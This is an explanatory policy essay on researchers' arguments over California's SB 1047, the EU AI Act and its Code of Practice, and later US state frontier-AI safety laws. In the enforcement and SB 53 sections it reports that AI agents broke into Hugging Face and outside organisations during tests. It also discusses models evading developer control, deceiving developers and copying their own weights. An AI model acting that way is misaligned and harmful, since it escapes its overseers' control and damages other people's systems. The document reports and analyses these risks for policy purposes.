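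## Why did other leading researchers oppose SB 1047?

Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun all argued against SB 1047 in 2024, but none of them opposed all AI regulation. Li wrote that she was "not anti-AI governance". Ng told Fortune (2024) that there were sensible proposals for regulating AI, but that this bill was not one of them. LeCun was one of 228 people who signed an *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto the bill. The signers said they supported thoughtful regulation grounded in evidence.

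Wiener kept changing the bill, so the dates of their criticisms matter. Ng criticized it in his newsletter, The Batch (2024), on 5 June. Li's essay appeared on 6 August, and researchers at the University of California published a letter the same week, so both preceded the main amendments. Ng wrote again after the Assembly had passed the final version, and LeCun had signed the veto letter by mid-September, so these later texts are a better guide to which objections remained after the amendments.

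### Should the law regulate uses instead of models?

Ng's central argument, made in an essay for TIME, was that the safety of an AI model depends much more on what people do with it than on the model itself. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The manufacturer cannot guarantee that nobody will use its motor in a bomb, so Ng thought it made more sense to regulate the blender than the motor. He praised measures against particular uses, such as a bill on non-consensual deepfake pornography that the US Senate had passed in July and federal guidance on fake product reviews.

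SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care to prevent a short list of very large harms, not to provide the guarantee that Ng described. The earlier text set a stricter standard, "reasonable assurance", but Lovely (2024), in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, pointed out that even this explicitly did not mean certainty. Li had similarly objected that no developer can predict every use of its model. Marcus, in *Dear Fei-Fei*, replied that the bill did not require this.

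The amendments did not address Ng's underlying objection, because the final bill still regulated models. In his examples of harm, the state can usually find the person responsible. But a terrorist who makes a pathogen with a chatbot's help is already breaking the law, and another rule about uses would do little to stop him. This is why governments restrict some general-purpose goods, such as ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that bombers also use as an explosive. Whether AI models are more like motors or more like ammonium nitrate depends on how much they add to what criminals can already do.

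The comparison with a motor is weakest when a model causes harm while acting with little human oversight. The user may have asked for something innocent, so there may be no harmful use to regulate.

Li also objected that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes while setting an "arbitrary" threshold based on computing power and cost. But the legislature did not need to address every risk in one bill. Newsom (2024) noted in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that the legislature had sent him several other bills that year, on problems including deepfakes, misinformation and online privacy.

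### Would it have ended open-weight releases?

All three opponents feared that companies would stop publishing the weights of their models. Li (2024) wrote in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* that the bill required a "kill switch" in every model above a certain threshold. She argued that programmers would hesitate to build on software that somebody else could delete, which would devastate the open-source community. LeCun predicted that without open-source AI there would be no academic research on large models and start-ups would "just die", though Meta would be fine.

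In May 2024, the AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched with universities and other companies, published *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. The group objected that a developer would have to be able to shut down its model and every model derived from it. No developer can do this once other people have downloaded the weights.

At that stage, the bill offered a "limited duty exemption" for safer models, but a developer had to determine before training whether its model would qualify. A model with a "hazardous capability" did not qualify, even if the capability appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out. Since fine-tuning can add almost any ability, the Alliance expected few models, if any, to qualify. It asked the legislature to make the exemption achievable, limit developers' duties to what they control, and add exceptions for open source.

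Wiener met some of these demands. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that he said two changes responded to the open-source community's concerns. One set a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, and the other limited key duties to models "controlled by the developer". Li's complaint about the kill switch was therefore out of date when she made it. One day after her essay appeared, Pillay and Booth (2024) described the exception for models outside a developer's control in *Renowned Experts Pen Support for California's Landmark AI Safety Bill*. Bengio and Marcus both corrected her on this point.

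The Alliance also feared that the law would freeze open-source AI at its 2024 level. The bill's $100 million threshold for training costs largely removes this concern. If the cost of matching a given model falls by a factor of 3.5 each year, as Bengio and colleagues estimated in *Science*, then $100 million in 2027 would pay for a model that cost about $4.3 billion in 2024. Developers could have continued to publish much better models without reaching the threshold. This worried Newsom, who thought smaller models might be just as dangerous.

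Part of the objection still applied, however. The developer of a covered model still had to consider what would happen if someone removed the model's safeguards, and could not release it if an unreasonable risk remained. If someone else spent $50,000 fine-tuning the published weights for an attack, the original developer might still be liable. Since a developer cannot monitor or recall published weights, the bill made it harder to publish the weights of a dangerous model than to sell access to it.

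Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that the amendments had reduced the harm to open source but that compliance would still be a significant burden. When the bill reached Newsom, the AI Alliance said again that it still had concerns, but it did not explain why it found the amendments inadequate.

Bengio largely accepted that the burden was real. In his reply to Li on 15 August, he wrote that compliance would "not be a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models much more advanced than today's. He did not consider open source good in all circumstances, and gave the example of an open model that people were using on a huge scale to generate child pornography. This violated the developer's terms of use, but the developer could no longer withdraw the model. However, that crime would not have counted as a critical harm under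 SB 1047.

Bengio wanted a democratic process to weigh the risks and benefits of powerful open models, so that the most reckless company would not decide for everyone. Li believed that policy must "empower open-source development". Apart from the error about the kill switch, they disagreed mostly about whether the state should ever be able to prevent an open release.

### Academic research and small companies

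Li predicted a "death knell" for academic AI, because students learn by studying open-weight models and universities have far less data and computing power than large companies. She acknowledged that academic models were below the bill's threshold, but wrote that they might exceed it if governments invested much more in public research. But a university that could spend over $100 million on one training run could presumably also afford a safety protocol. The bill would also have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The bill's sponsors argued in *Setting the Record Straight* that CalCompute would give academics and open-source developers the computing power they need.

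The risk to universities was therefore mainly indirect, since their researchers depend on the models that companies publish. Joseph Gonzalez of Berkeley, who signed the veto letter, wrote that open models are essential for AI research, including research on safety. Ng agreed that academics need open models to find problems in advanced AI and propose solutions. This is a serious drawback of restricting open releases. A developer could share weights privately with selected researchers, but fewer people would then study the model, and the developer might choose the researchers least likely to embarrass it.

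Li and Ng also worried about small firms. Ng expected companies to hire "armies of lawyers" to interpret ambiguous requirements. Bengio replied that the $100 million threshold would protect start-ups, and Marcus doubted that a company able to spend so much on training could be "little tech". Ng wrote that the dollar thresholds and the removal of the criminal perjury provision had made the bill "less bad". The remaining risk for most start-ups was that larger companies would publish fewer models for them to build on.

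Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, also objected to the "reasonable care" standard. In a comment on the veto letter, he argued that companies would have to guess what courts would consider reasonable. The safest course would be to do what everyone else did, so companies would be reluctant to try new approaches to safety. This fear had some basis, because the bill let courts compare a developer's protocol with those of its competitors. But ordinary negligence law creates a similar incentive in other industries, and companies there still improve their safety practices.

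### Were the feared harms speculative?

The University of California letter put most emphasis on the science. Faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from seven campuses signed it, along with postdocs and students from Stanford and the University of Southern California. They argued that the bill would damage California's economy for "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical public benefits", as quoted by CalChamber (2024), a business lobby that also opposed the bill. The researchers called the forecasting of AI risks and the assessment of models' capabilities unscientific. They also expected the bill to reduce open releases and considered its exceptions for open-weight models insufficient.

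After the veto, Ng (2024) wrote in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* that regulation should be based on "science, not science-fiction". He called the measures SB 1047 would have required "security theater" that would raise costs without making anyone safer.

LeCun's objection was more about timing. A day after Hinton endorsed the AI employees' letter in September, LeCun wrote that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. According to VentureBeat, he blamed their inexperience and their naivety about how difficult the next steps would be. He was probably referring to the employees, because he also accused the supporters of overestimating their employer's lead, and inexperience hardly describes Hinton or Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him.

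Some critics thought the dangers were imaginary, and no amendment could have satisfied them. Bengio called the risks "foreseeable", but no AI-assisted attack had yet killed large numbers of people, and he had admitted some uncertainty in his letter of 7 August.

The researchers' criticism of capability tests is especially important because Bengio, Hinton and Russell had themselves acknowledged in *Science* that such tests can miss dangers. A law that requires poor tests may give the public false confidence. But if nobody can measure the danger well, developers cannot know that their models are harmless either. Ng would fund research and wait for specific harms to regulate. Bengio would require developers to take precautions in the meantime, which makes more sense when a mistake could kill thousands of people than when the state can correct it later.

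The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 made harm by autonomous AI harder to dismiss as science fiction, though it caused no mass casualties. Even if LeCun is right that engineering failures were the main cause, a duty to take reasonable care would cover those failures too.

### What did the opponents believe about alignment?

Li did not mention alignment or loss of control in her essay, but this doesn't imply that she thinks alignment is easy. Her arguments about universities and open source don't depend on that, and someone who believes alignment is very difficult could still think SB 1047 was a bad way to address it.

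In late 2023, Ng described an experiment in which he gave GPT-4 a pretend command for starting a nuclear war, then told it that people were the biggest cause of carbon emissions and that reducing emissions was important. However he worded the prompt, GPT-4 never used the command and suggested things like a publicity campaign. Ng concluded that a misaligned AI was extremely unlikely to wipe out humanity by accident while pursuing a badly specified goal.

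The experiment is some evidence that training can teach a model to avoid an obvious catastrophe. It is weaker evidence about how a more capable system would behave while pursuing a goal for weeks in ways its developers did not anticipate. It also does not rebut Bengio's point that a system can understand people's purpose without serving it.

LeCun has proposed a different kind of AI, which he calls objective-driven. Such a system would predict the consequences of its possible actions and choose one that serves the goals people have given it, within guardrails that it cannot override. Its designers would build control into the architecture instead of trying to instil good behaviour through training. He has called the worry that AI threatens humanity's existence "complete B.S." in TechCrunch's *Meta’s Yann LeCun says worries about AI’s existential threat are ‘complete B.S.’* (2024).

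LeCun's proposal partly resembles Russell's hope for AI that is safe by design. But people would still have to write the goals and guardrails, and Russell and Bengio doubt that anyone can write them completely. The models that companies were training in 2024 also did not work this way. If LeCun's design succeeds, its developers should easily be able to show that they took reasonable care, so his optimism is a weak reason to oppose requiring such care.

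### Financial interests on both sides

Lovely, who supported the bill, reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had recently backed Li's billion-dollar start-up. The firm was campaigning hard against SB 1047. *Fortune* did not mention the investment when it published her essay. LeCun worked for Meta, which opposed the bill and published open-weight models, though he signed the veto letter as a professor at New York University. Ng sat on the board of Amazon, which belonged to a trade association that opposed the bill. TIME listed his positions at several AI companies and an investment fund, but not his Amazon seat.

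Opponents, in turn, accused supporters of regulation of self-interest. Ng claimed that some companies with proprietary models had lobbied for regulation to "kneecap" their open-source competitors. One signer of the veto letter alleged that supporters had set up companies to profit from the bill, but named nobody. Other critics had pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, co-founded Gray Swan, which tests AI systems for safety. He gave up his stake in July 2024. Fortune also reported that he advised Elon Musk's company xAI and that his center received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation. According to a note on Bengio's essay, Wiener's office had facilitated it, which is evidence of political coordination rather than financial interest.

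Ng's accusation does not fit SB 1047 well, because the companies best placed to benefit from a burden on open-source competitors mostly did not want the bill. OpenAI and Google, which sold access to proprietary models, opposed it. Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement before giving its cautious support.

A financial interest is a reason to check someone's claims, but it does not make them false. Anyone can check Li's statement about the kill switch against the text of the bill, and it would be wrong even if she had no investors. Predictions that start-ups will fail or companies will leave the state are harder to check, so a financial interest matters more there. It is also hard to tell whether money influenced someone's opinion, since investors and employers often choose people who already agree with them.

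### The 2025 expert report and later positions

After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group to study frontier models and their risks. Li co-led it with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. The group published its final report on 17 June 2025.

The report recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and tests, that independent evaluators receive legal protection, and that governments protect whistleblowers and collect reports of serious incidents. These ideas overlap considerably with SB 1047, but the report did not propose the bill's shutdown requirement or its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. It also warned against using training compute alone to decide which developers a rule covers, as Li had in 2024.

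The report was closer to Bengio than to Ng on speculative harms. It argued that policy should consider dangers nobody has yet observed, noting that people did not need to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. It also found that evidence about AI-assisted weapons and loss of control had grown since the draft three months earlier. The report was a group's work and endorsed no particular bill, so it doesn't prove that Li had changed her mind about SB 1047, but it shows that she could support several of the same safeguards when they came without new liability or restrictions on open models. SB 53, the transparency law that Newsom signed that September, drew on the report.

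Decoded's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* reported in 2025 that some other critics of SB 1047 also supported a milder measure, a California bill for voluntary AI testing. That is a smaller concession, because a company could decline to take part.

Ng and LeCun have changed their views less. In July 2025 Ng said he was disappointed that Congress had dropped a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. That November, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model to automate much of an espionage campaign, LeCun told Senator Chris Murphy that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him with dubious studies. LeCun has since left Meta to start his own company and still rejects the warnings, which counts against the idea that he was merely defending his employer.

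## What part did AI scientists play in the EU's rules for general-purpose models?

The EU's AI Act also started from Ng's principle that the law should regulate uses instead of models. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring, imposed strict duties on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and left most other software alone.

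Russell and other scientists warned that this approach missed the most powerful systems. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 places binding duties on companies that build general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. The scientists had asked for such duties before the Act was adopted, but there is little direct evidence that their advice led to them. Bengio's influence is easier to trace in the later Code of Practice, because he helped to write it.

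### How general-purpose models entered the draft

The 2021 draft assessed each system by its "intended purpose". A language model has no single purpose, so the draft offered no clear way to classify it. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compared the problem to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

Slovenia, which chaired the negotiations among national governments in late 2021, added an article on general-purpose AI systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). The article largely exempted them. Science Business' *EU Artificial Intelligence Act not futureproof, experts warn MEPs* (2022) reported that amendments from that November said general-purpose systems "should not trigger any of the requirements". A company that built such a system into a recruitment tool would have the duties that apply to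 high-risk systems, while the original developer would have none.

At a European Parliament hearing on 21 March 2022, Russell said that many AI researchers found the exemption "puzzling". He wanted the large vendors to assess their systems for accuracy and fairness, because they have data and design information that their smaller European customers lack. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, asked the members to imagine that Airbus bought an engine it was not allowed to look inside, and was then solely liable when the plane crashed. This argument depends on who can best find a fault, so it holds even if alignment turns out to be easy.

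*FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) reported that Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two members leading the Parliament's work on the Act, wanted "as few exclusions as possible". So the advice reached someone who could act on it. But Tegmark's organization published the newsletter, and Tudorache may already have held this view.

ChatGPT probably mattered more than the warnings eight months earlier. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that its popularity surprised EU legislators, which suggests that the warnings had not fully prepared them. In April 2023 another group of experts, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, urged the EU to treat general-purpose AI as a serious risk (Hendrix, 2023, *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*). Gebru is best known for her work on bias and has little sympathy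 for warnings about extinction, so researchers who disagreed about much else supported the demand.

In June 2023 the Parliament voted for duties on the developers of foundation models, then a common name for large models that others can adapt to many tasks. Bengio and Russell testified in the US Senate six weeks later, so the Parliament cannot have taken the idea from their testimony.

More than 160 executives protested against the Parliament's text that month, and LeCun signed their letter, RTÉ reported. They objected in the *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission* that the law would heavily regulate foundation models "regardless of their use cases". They expected it to damage Europe's competitiveness without dealing effectively with the real problems.

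### The dispute of November 2023

With the negotiations nearly over, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. In a joint paper, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, based on principles the G7 had agreed. Developers would publish technical information about their models, the models' intended uses and the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*. A European body could draw up guidelines, but there would be no sanctions at first. The law itself would cover AI systems and their uses.

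Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, two start-ups that built foundation models, had pressed for lighter rules. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the Act should remain a product safety law and that a model was more like a programming language than a product. That comparison, like Ng's with an electric motor, leaves out how much a model might help someone make a weapon.

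MEDEF and BDI, the main business federations of France and Germany, sent the negotiators a letter, which Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported on 17 November. According to the Hermes Center, a digital rights group, the federations would accept only basic transparency duties for foundation models. Ten days later, technology associations complained in DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023) that the proposals had unclear and conflicting definitions. The criticism was fair, but the negotiators were still rewriting the text and could fix the definitions without abandoning binding rules.

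Supporters of binding duties replied in several letters. Atomium-EISMD (2023), a European science and democracy organization, wrote to the leaders of the three countries on 26 November. It warned that letting each company or sector write its own rules would create a confusing patchwork that was harder for regulators to supervise and more expensive for companies to follow. Euronews (2023) described the signers as AI experts. Two days later, other experts told the German government that a weakened Act would be a "historic failure".

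Some supporters also disputed that self-regulation would help small European firms. The Centre for Future Generations' *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future* pointed out that companies building applications would have to obey the law while the few large developers of the underlying models regulated themselves. Russell had made the same argument in 2022. AI4People's *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023) cited a European association of 45,000 small digital businesses that wanted binding rules for foundation models.

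The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December that gave developers binding duties and kept codes as a voluntary way to show compliance. The letters may have made it harder for the three governments to hold out, but other pressures are enough to explain the outcome. The Parliament had demanded binding duties since June, and Thierry Breton, the responsible commissioner, had publicly criticized the three governments. Bengio, Hinton and Russell had released the early version of their *Science* article in October, so the negotiators could easily have known their views, but that does not show that those views changed anyone's position.

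### What the Act requires

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training content. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before then. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation duties.

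Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. In December 2023, probably only GPT-4 and Google's Gemini exceeded the threshold. The imaginary training run described earlier, at 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, would use 18 times that much compute.

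The Commission can also designate a smaller model with comparable capabilities, for example after independent scientists warn about it. This power partly addresses Newsom's objection that SB 1047 did not cover smaller models.

Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported that the Commission counts loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons among the risks. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explained that these duties apply even to models released under an open licence.

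The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion. Under SB 1047, the imaginary developer's first fine would have been at most $15 million.

The table compares the EU's rules with what Bengio and Russell asked for in Europe and in the US Senate.

| What the scientists asked for | What the EU adopted | Match |
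|---|---|---|
| Assessment of general-purpose systems by their developers (Russell, 2022) | Duties on the developer of the model | Yes |
| Registration above a compute threshold (Bengio) | Notification at 10^25 FLOP | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents (both) | A legal duty for models with systemic risk | Yes |
| Independent audits (both) | Evaluation under the Act; outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | Partly |
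| Removal of unsafe systems from the market (Russell) | The Commission may order it, but a violation does not trigger it automatically | Partly |
| Licences (both) | None | No |
| Proof of safety before full training (Bengio) or release (Russell) | The developer's own assessment | No |

The EU adopted the scientists' demands to give regulators information but rejected those that would make developers wait for permission. A company can release its model without the Commission's approval, so the Commission must find any problems and intervene afterward. This approach works better for cyberattacks than for loss of control, which may be impossible to reverse.

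### Bengio and the Code of Practice

The Act describes the duties in a few general sentences. In September 2024 the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, appointed independent experts to write a Code of Practice that would give companies more detail. Bengio chaired the working group on technical measures against systemic risk. Markus Anderljung, lead author of the 2023 paper on licensing, was a vice-chair of the group on governance. About a thousand companies, researchers and civil society groups could comment on the drafts.

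The final Code of 10 July 2025 has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to models with systemic risk. If the imaginary developer signs it, it has to take these steps:

1. Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, it writes a framework that explains when it will test the model, how much risk it will accept and what it will do if the risk is higher.
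2. It identifies the risks. It must always consider weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and it must look for others.
3. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. Outside evaluators must test the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.
4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, with a margin for error. If they are not, it must add safeguards or keep the model off the market.
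5. It protects the model's weights against theft.
6. It sends the AI Office a report, normally before release, with its evidence and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable.
7. After release, it monitors the model and reports serious incidents. It has two days if the model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and five if there is a serious security breach, such as a model copying its own weights elsewhere.

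In its report to the AI Office, the company has to argue that the risk is acceptable. This makes the report close to a safety case, and it goes further than the protocol that SB 1047 required. But the company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, whereas Bengio and colleagues, writing in *Science*, had wanted governments to set the limits.

Bengio and the other chairs revised the drafts while under pressure from several sides. Early versions required every developer of a powerful model to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but the March 2025 draft made this optional. Civil society groups protested, and some complained that the largest developers had better access to the chairs. Meta and Google criticized the drafts as too demanding, and the US government also objected to the Code. Developers still had to assess loss of control, the risk that worries Bengio most. His position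 as a chair may help explain this, but other chairs shared his concerns, and the Act's preamble already mentioned the risk.

A week before the Code came out, more than 40 European executives, including Mensch, asked the Commission to postpone parts of the Act for two years. The Commission refused to delay the duties for general-purpose models. Mistral then signed the Code, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, where LeCun still worked, refused to sign because it thought the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show in another way that it meets them.

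### The changes of 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus. It mainly postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and, for AI in products such as medical devices, to August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The law also added new prohibitions and stronger enforcement tools.

While the EU was still negotiating the change, experts and organizations sent another *Open Letter* to the Parliament and the member states. They complained that the Commission had gone far beyond the technical changes it was supposed to make and had not followed basic democratic procedures. They introduced themselves as defenders of fundamental rights and consumers, so their letter is weak evidence of what machine learning scientists thought. The Omnibus also kept the duties Bengio and Russell care about most, those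 for powerful general-purpose models.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could enforce the duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines. The unit that would test the models had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The AI Office also opened an anonymous channel for whistleblowers (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

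The first formal requests for information went out in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said about ten companies with the most advanced models had been asked about safety and about 20 companies about copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release.

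By 11 September, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had entered three outside organizations during tests. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that a Commission spokesman told the developers that day to "get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall models. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described the incidents as the first test of the AI Act's enforcement.

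Both incidents happened during testing, and some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research puts testing beyond the Commission's reach, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. A Commission official replied that the Act does not apply to a test as such but does apply if the model gets out and affects the EU market, as Punto Informatico reported in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

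On 6 November the AI Office again questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many incidents there had been, which of them took place in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported.

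In June the Commission had appointed a panel of 60 independent experts to advise on enforcement. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* lists Bengio and Anderljung as members. The panel contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission did not say which members proposed them, so Bengio's own contribution is unknown.

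Russell has been pressing the EU from outside. In February, he told members of the Parliament in Brussels that "we are on a trajectory towards a loss of control," as PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* reported. In November, he joined several organizations and two members of the Parliament in an open letter to the EU's heads of government, which Uuk (2026) summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The signers wanted the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties rely on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

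## Which US laws followed the SB 1047 veto?

By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had laws on the safety of frontier models. All three require large developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. None imposes SB 1047's duty of reasonable care or lets officials stop a release. A fourth law, California's SB 813, creates a voluntary scheme for outside assessments. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported an early draft of SB 813 that would have protected certified companies from most lawsuits. Congress has passed no general AI safety law.

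### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) called SB 53 the country's first frontier AI safety law and SB 1047 its stricter predecessor.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by its developer. The imaginary company's training run of 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP would count, whatever it cost. But most of the duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue could train a frontier model without writing a safety plan. It would still have to publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements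 about catastrophic risk.

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it uses, how it protects the weights and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must follow this framework. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, and it normally sends the state a confidential summary about internal use every three months.

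SB 53 addresses loss of control more directly than SB 1047 did. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. One of the listed causes is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The reporting duty is narrower. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model's deception of its developer counts if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. So OpenAI might not have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face unless its agents had also deceived the company in that way.

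Legislators had weakened the bill before they passed it. California Legislature records show that they limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation. They also dropped a requirement for annual independent audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Only the Attorney General can seek the fine. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue, so bad publicity may deter it more than the fine does.

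The law's preamble credits the expert group that Li co-led with "sound principles" for policy.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. TechCrunch reported at the time that Hinton and Bengio had championed it. The version they supported, which was closer to SB 1047, prohibited large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

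Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the text close to SB 53. The final version covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

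Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It covers developers of the same size and uses California's definition of catastrophic risk. These developers must report critical incidents to the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). The fines match New York's, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft.

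SB 315 is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an annual audit begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs. It must report whether the developer substantially complied with the law, describe any important deviations, assess the company's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest. State officials can read the report, and the company must publish a summary.

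Bengio and Russell had both asked the US Senate for independent audits, and SB 315 partly meets that demand. But the auditor mainly checks whether a company has followed rules it largely wrote itself. If those rules are vague, the company could pass the audit and still release a dangerous model.

OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported SB 315. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but both bills required annual audits, so audits were probably not its main objection. SB 315 does not make developers liable for a catastrophe, and it bars private lawsuits under the act, as does New York's law, according to Wilson Sonsini. Victims in both states can still sue under ordinary negligence law.

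### SB 813 and the scientists' letter

On 17 April 2025, Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Lessig and 17 others asked California's legislators to pass SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney. In a letter published by Fathom (2025), which sponsored the bill, they called it "the most responsive, well-designed model yet". Independent groups of experts would set safety standards and certify AI systems that met them. The signers argued that these groups could update their standards faster than a government agency. Participation would be voluntary, and companies that took part would receive "certain legal protections", which the signers did not describe.

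Under that draft, a defendant sued over an injury or property damage could escape liability by showing that the AI system had a certificate at the time. The only exception was intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this "near total immunity" and gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified software for self-driving cars but puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the software's developer.

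This is hard to reconcile with the scientists' position on liability in *Science*. Under the draft, a certified developer could foresee a harm, neglect to prevent it and owe nothing. The developer in the earlier liability example, if certified, would expect to owe almost nothing, so it would buy its $200 million safeguard only if the certifier required it.

The certifiers were supposed to demand "heightened care", which is more than negligence law requires, and to check for dangers such as models copying themselves to other computers. Newsom had vetoed compulsory rules seven months earlier, so an incentive may have seemed the only way to get outside experts into AI companies. But the exchange depended on those experts being able to recognize a safe model, and Bengio and Russell doubt that anyone can yet do so for highly capable systems. Fathom itself hoped to become a certifier, and the committee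 expected certifiers to compete for customers by lowering their standards.

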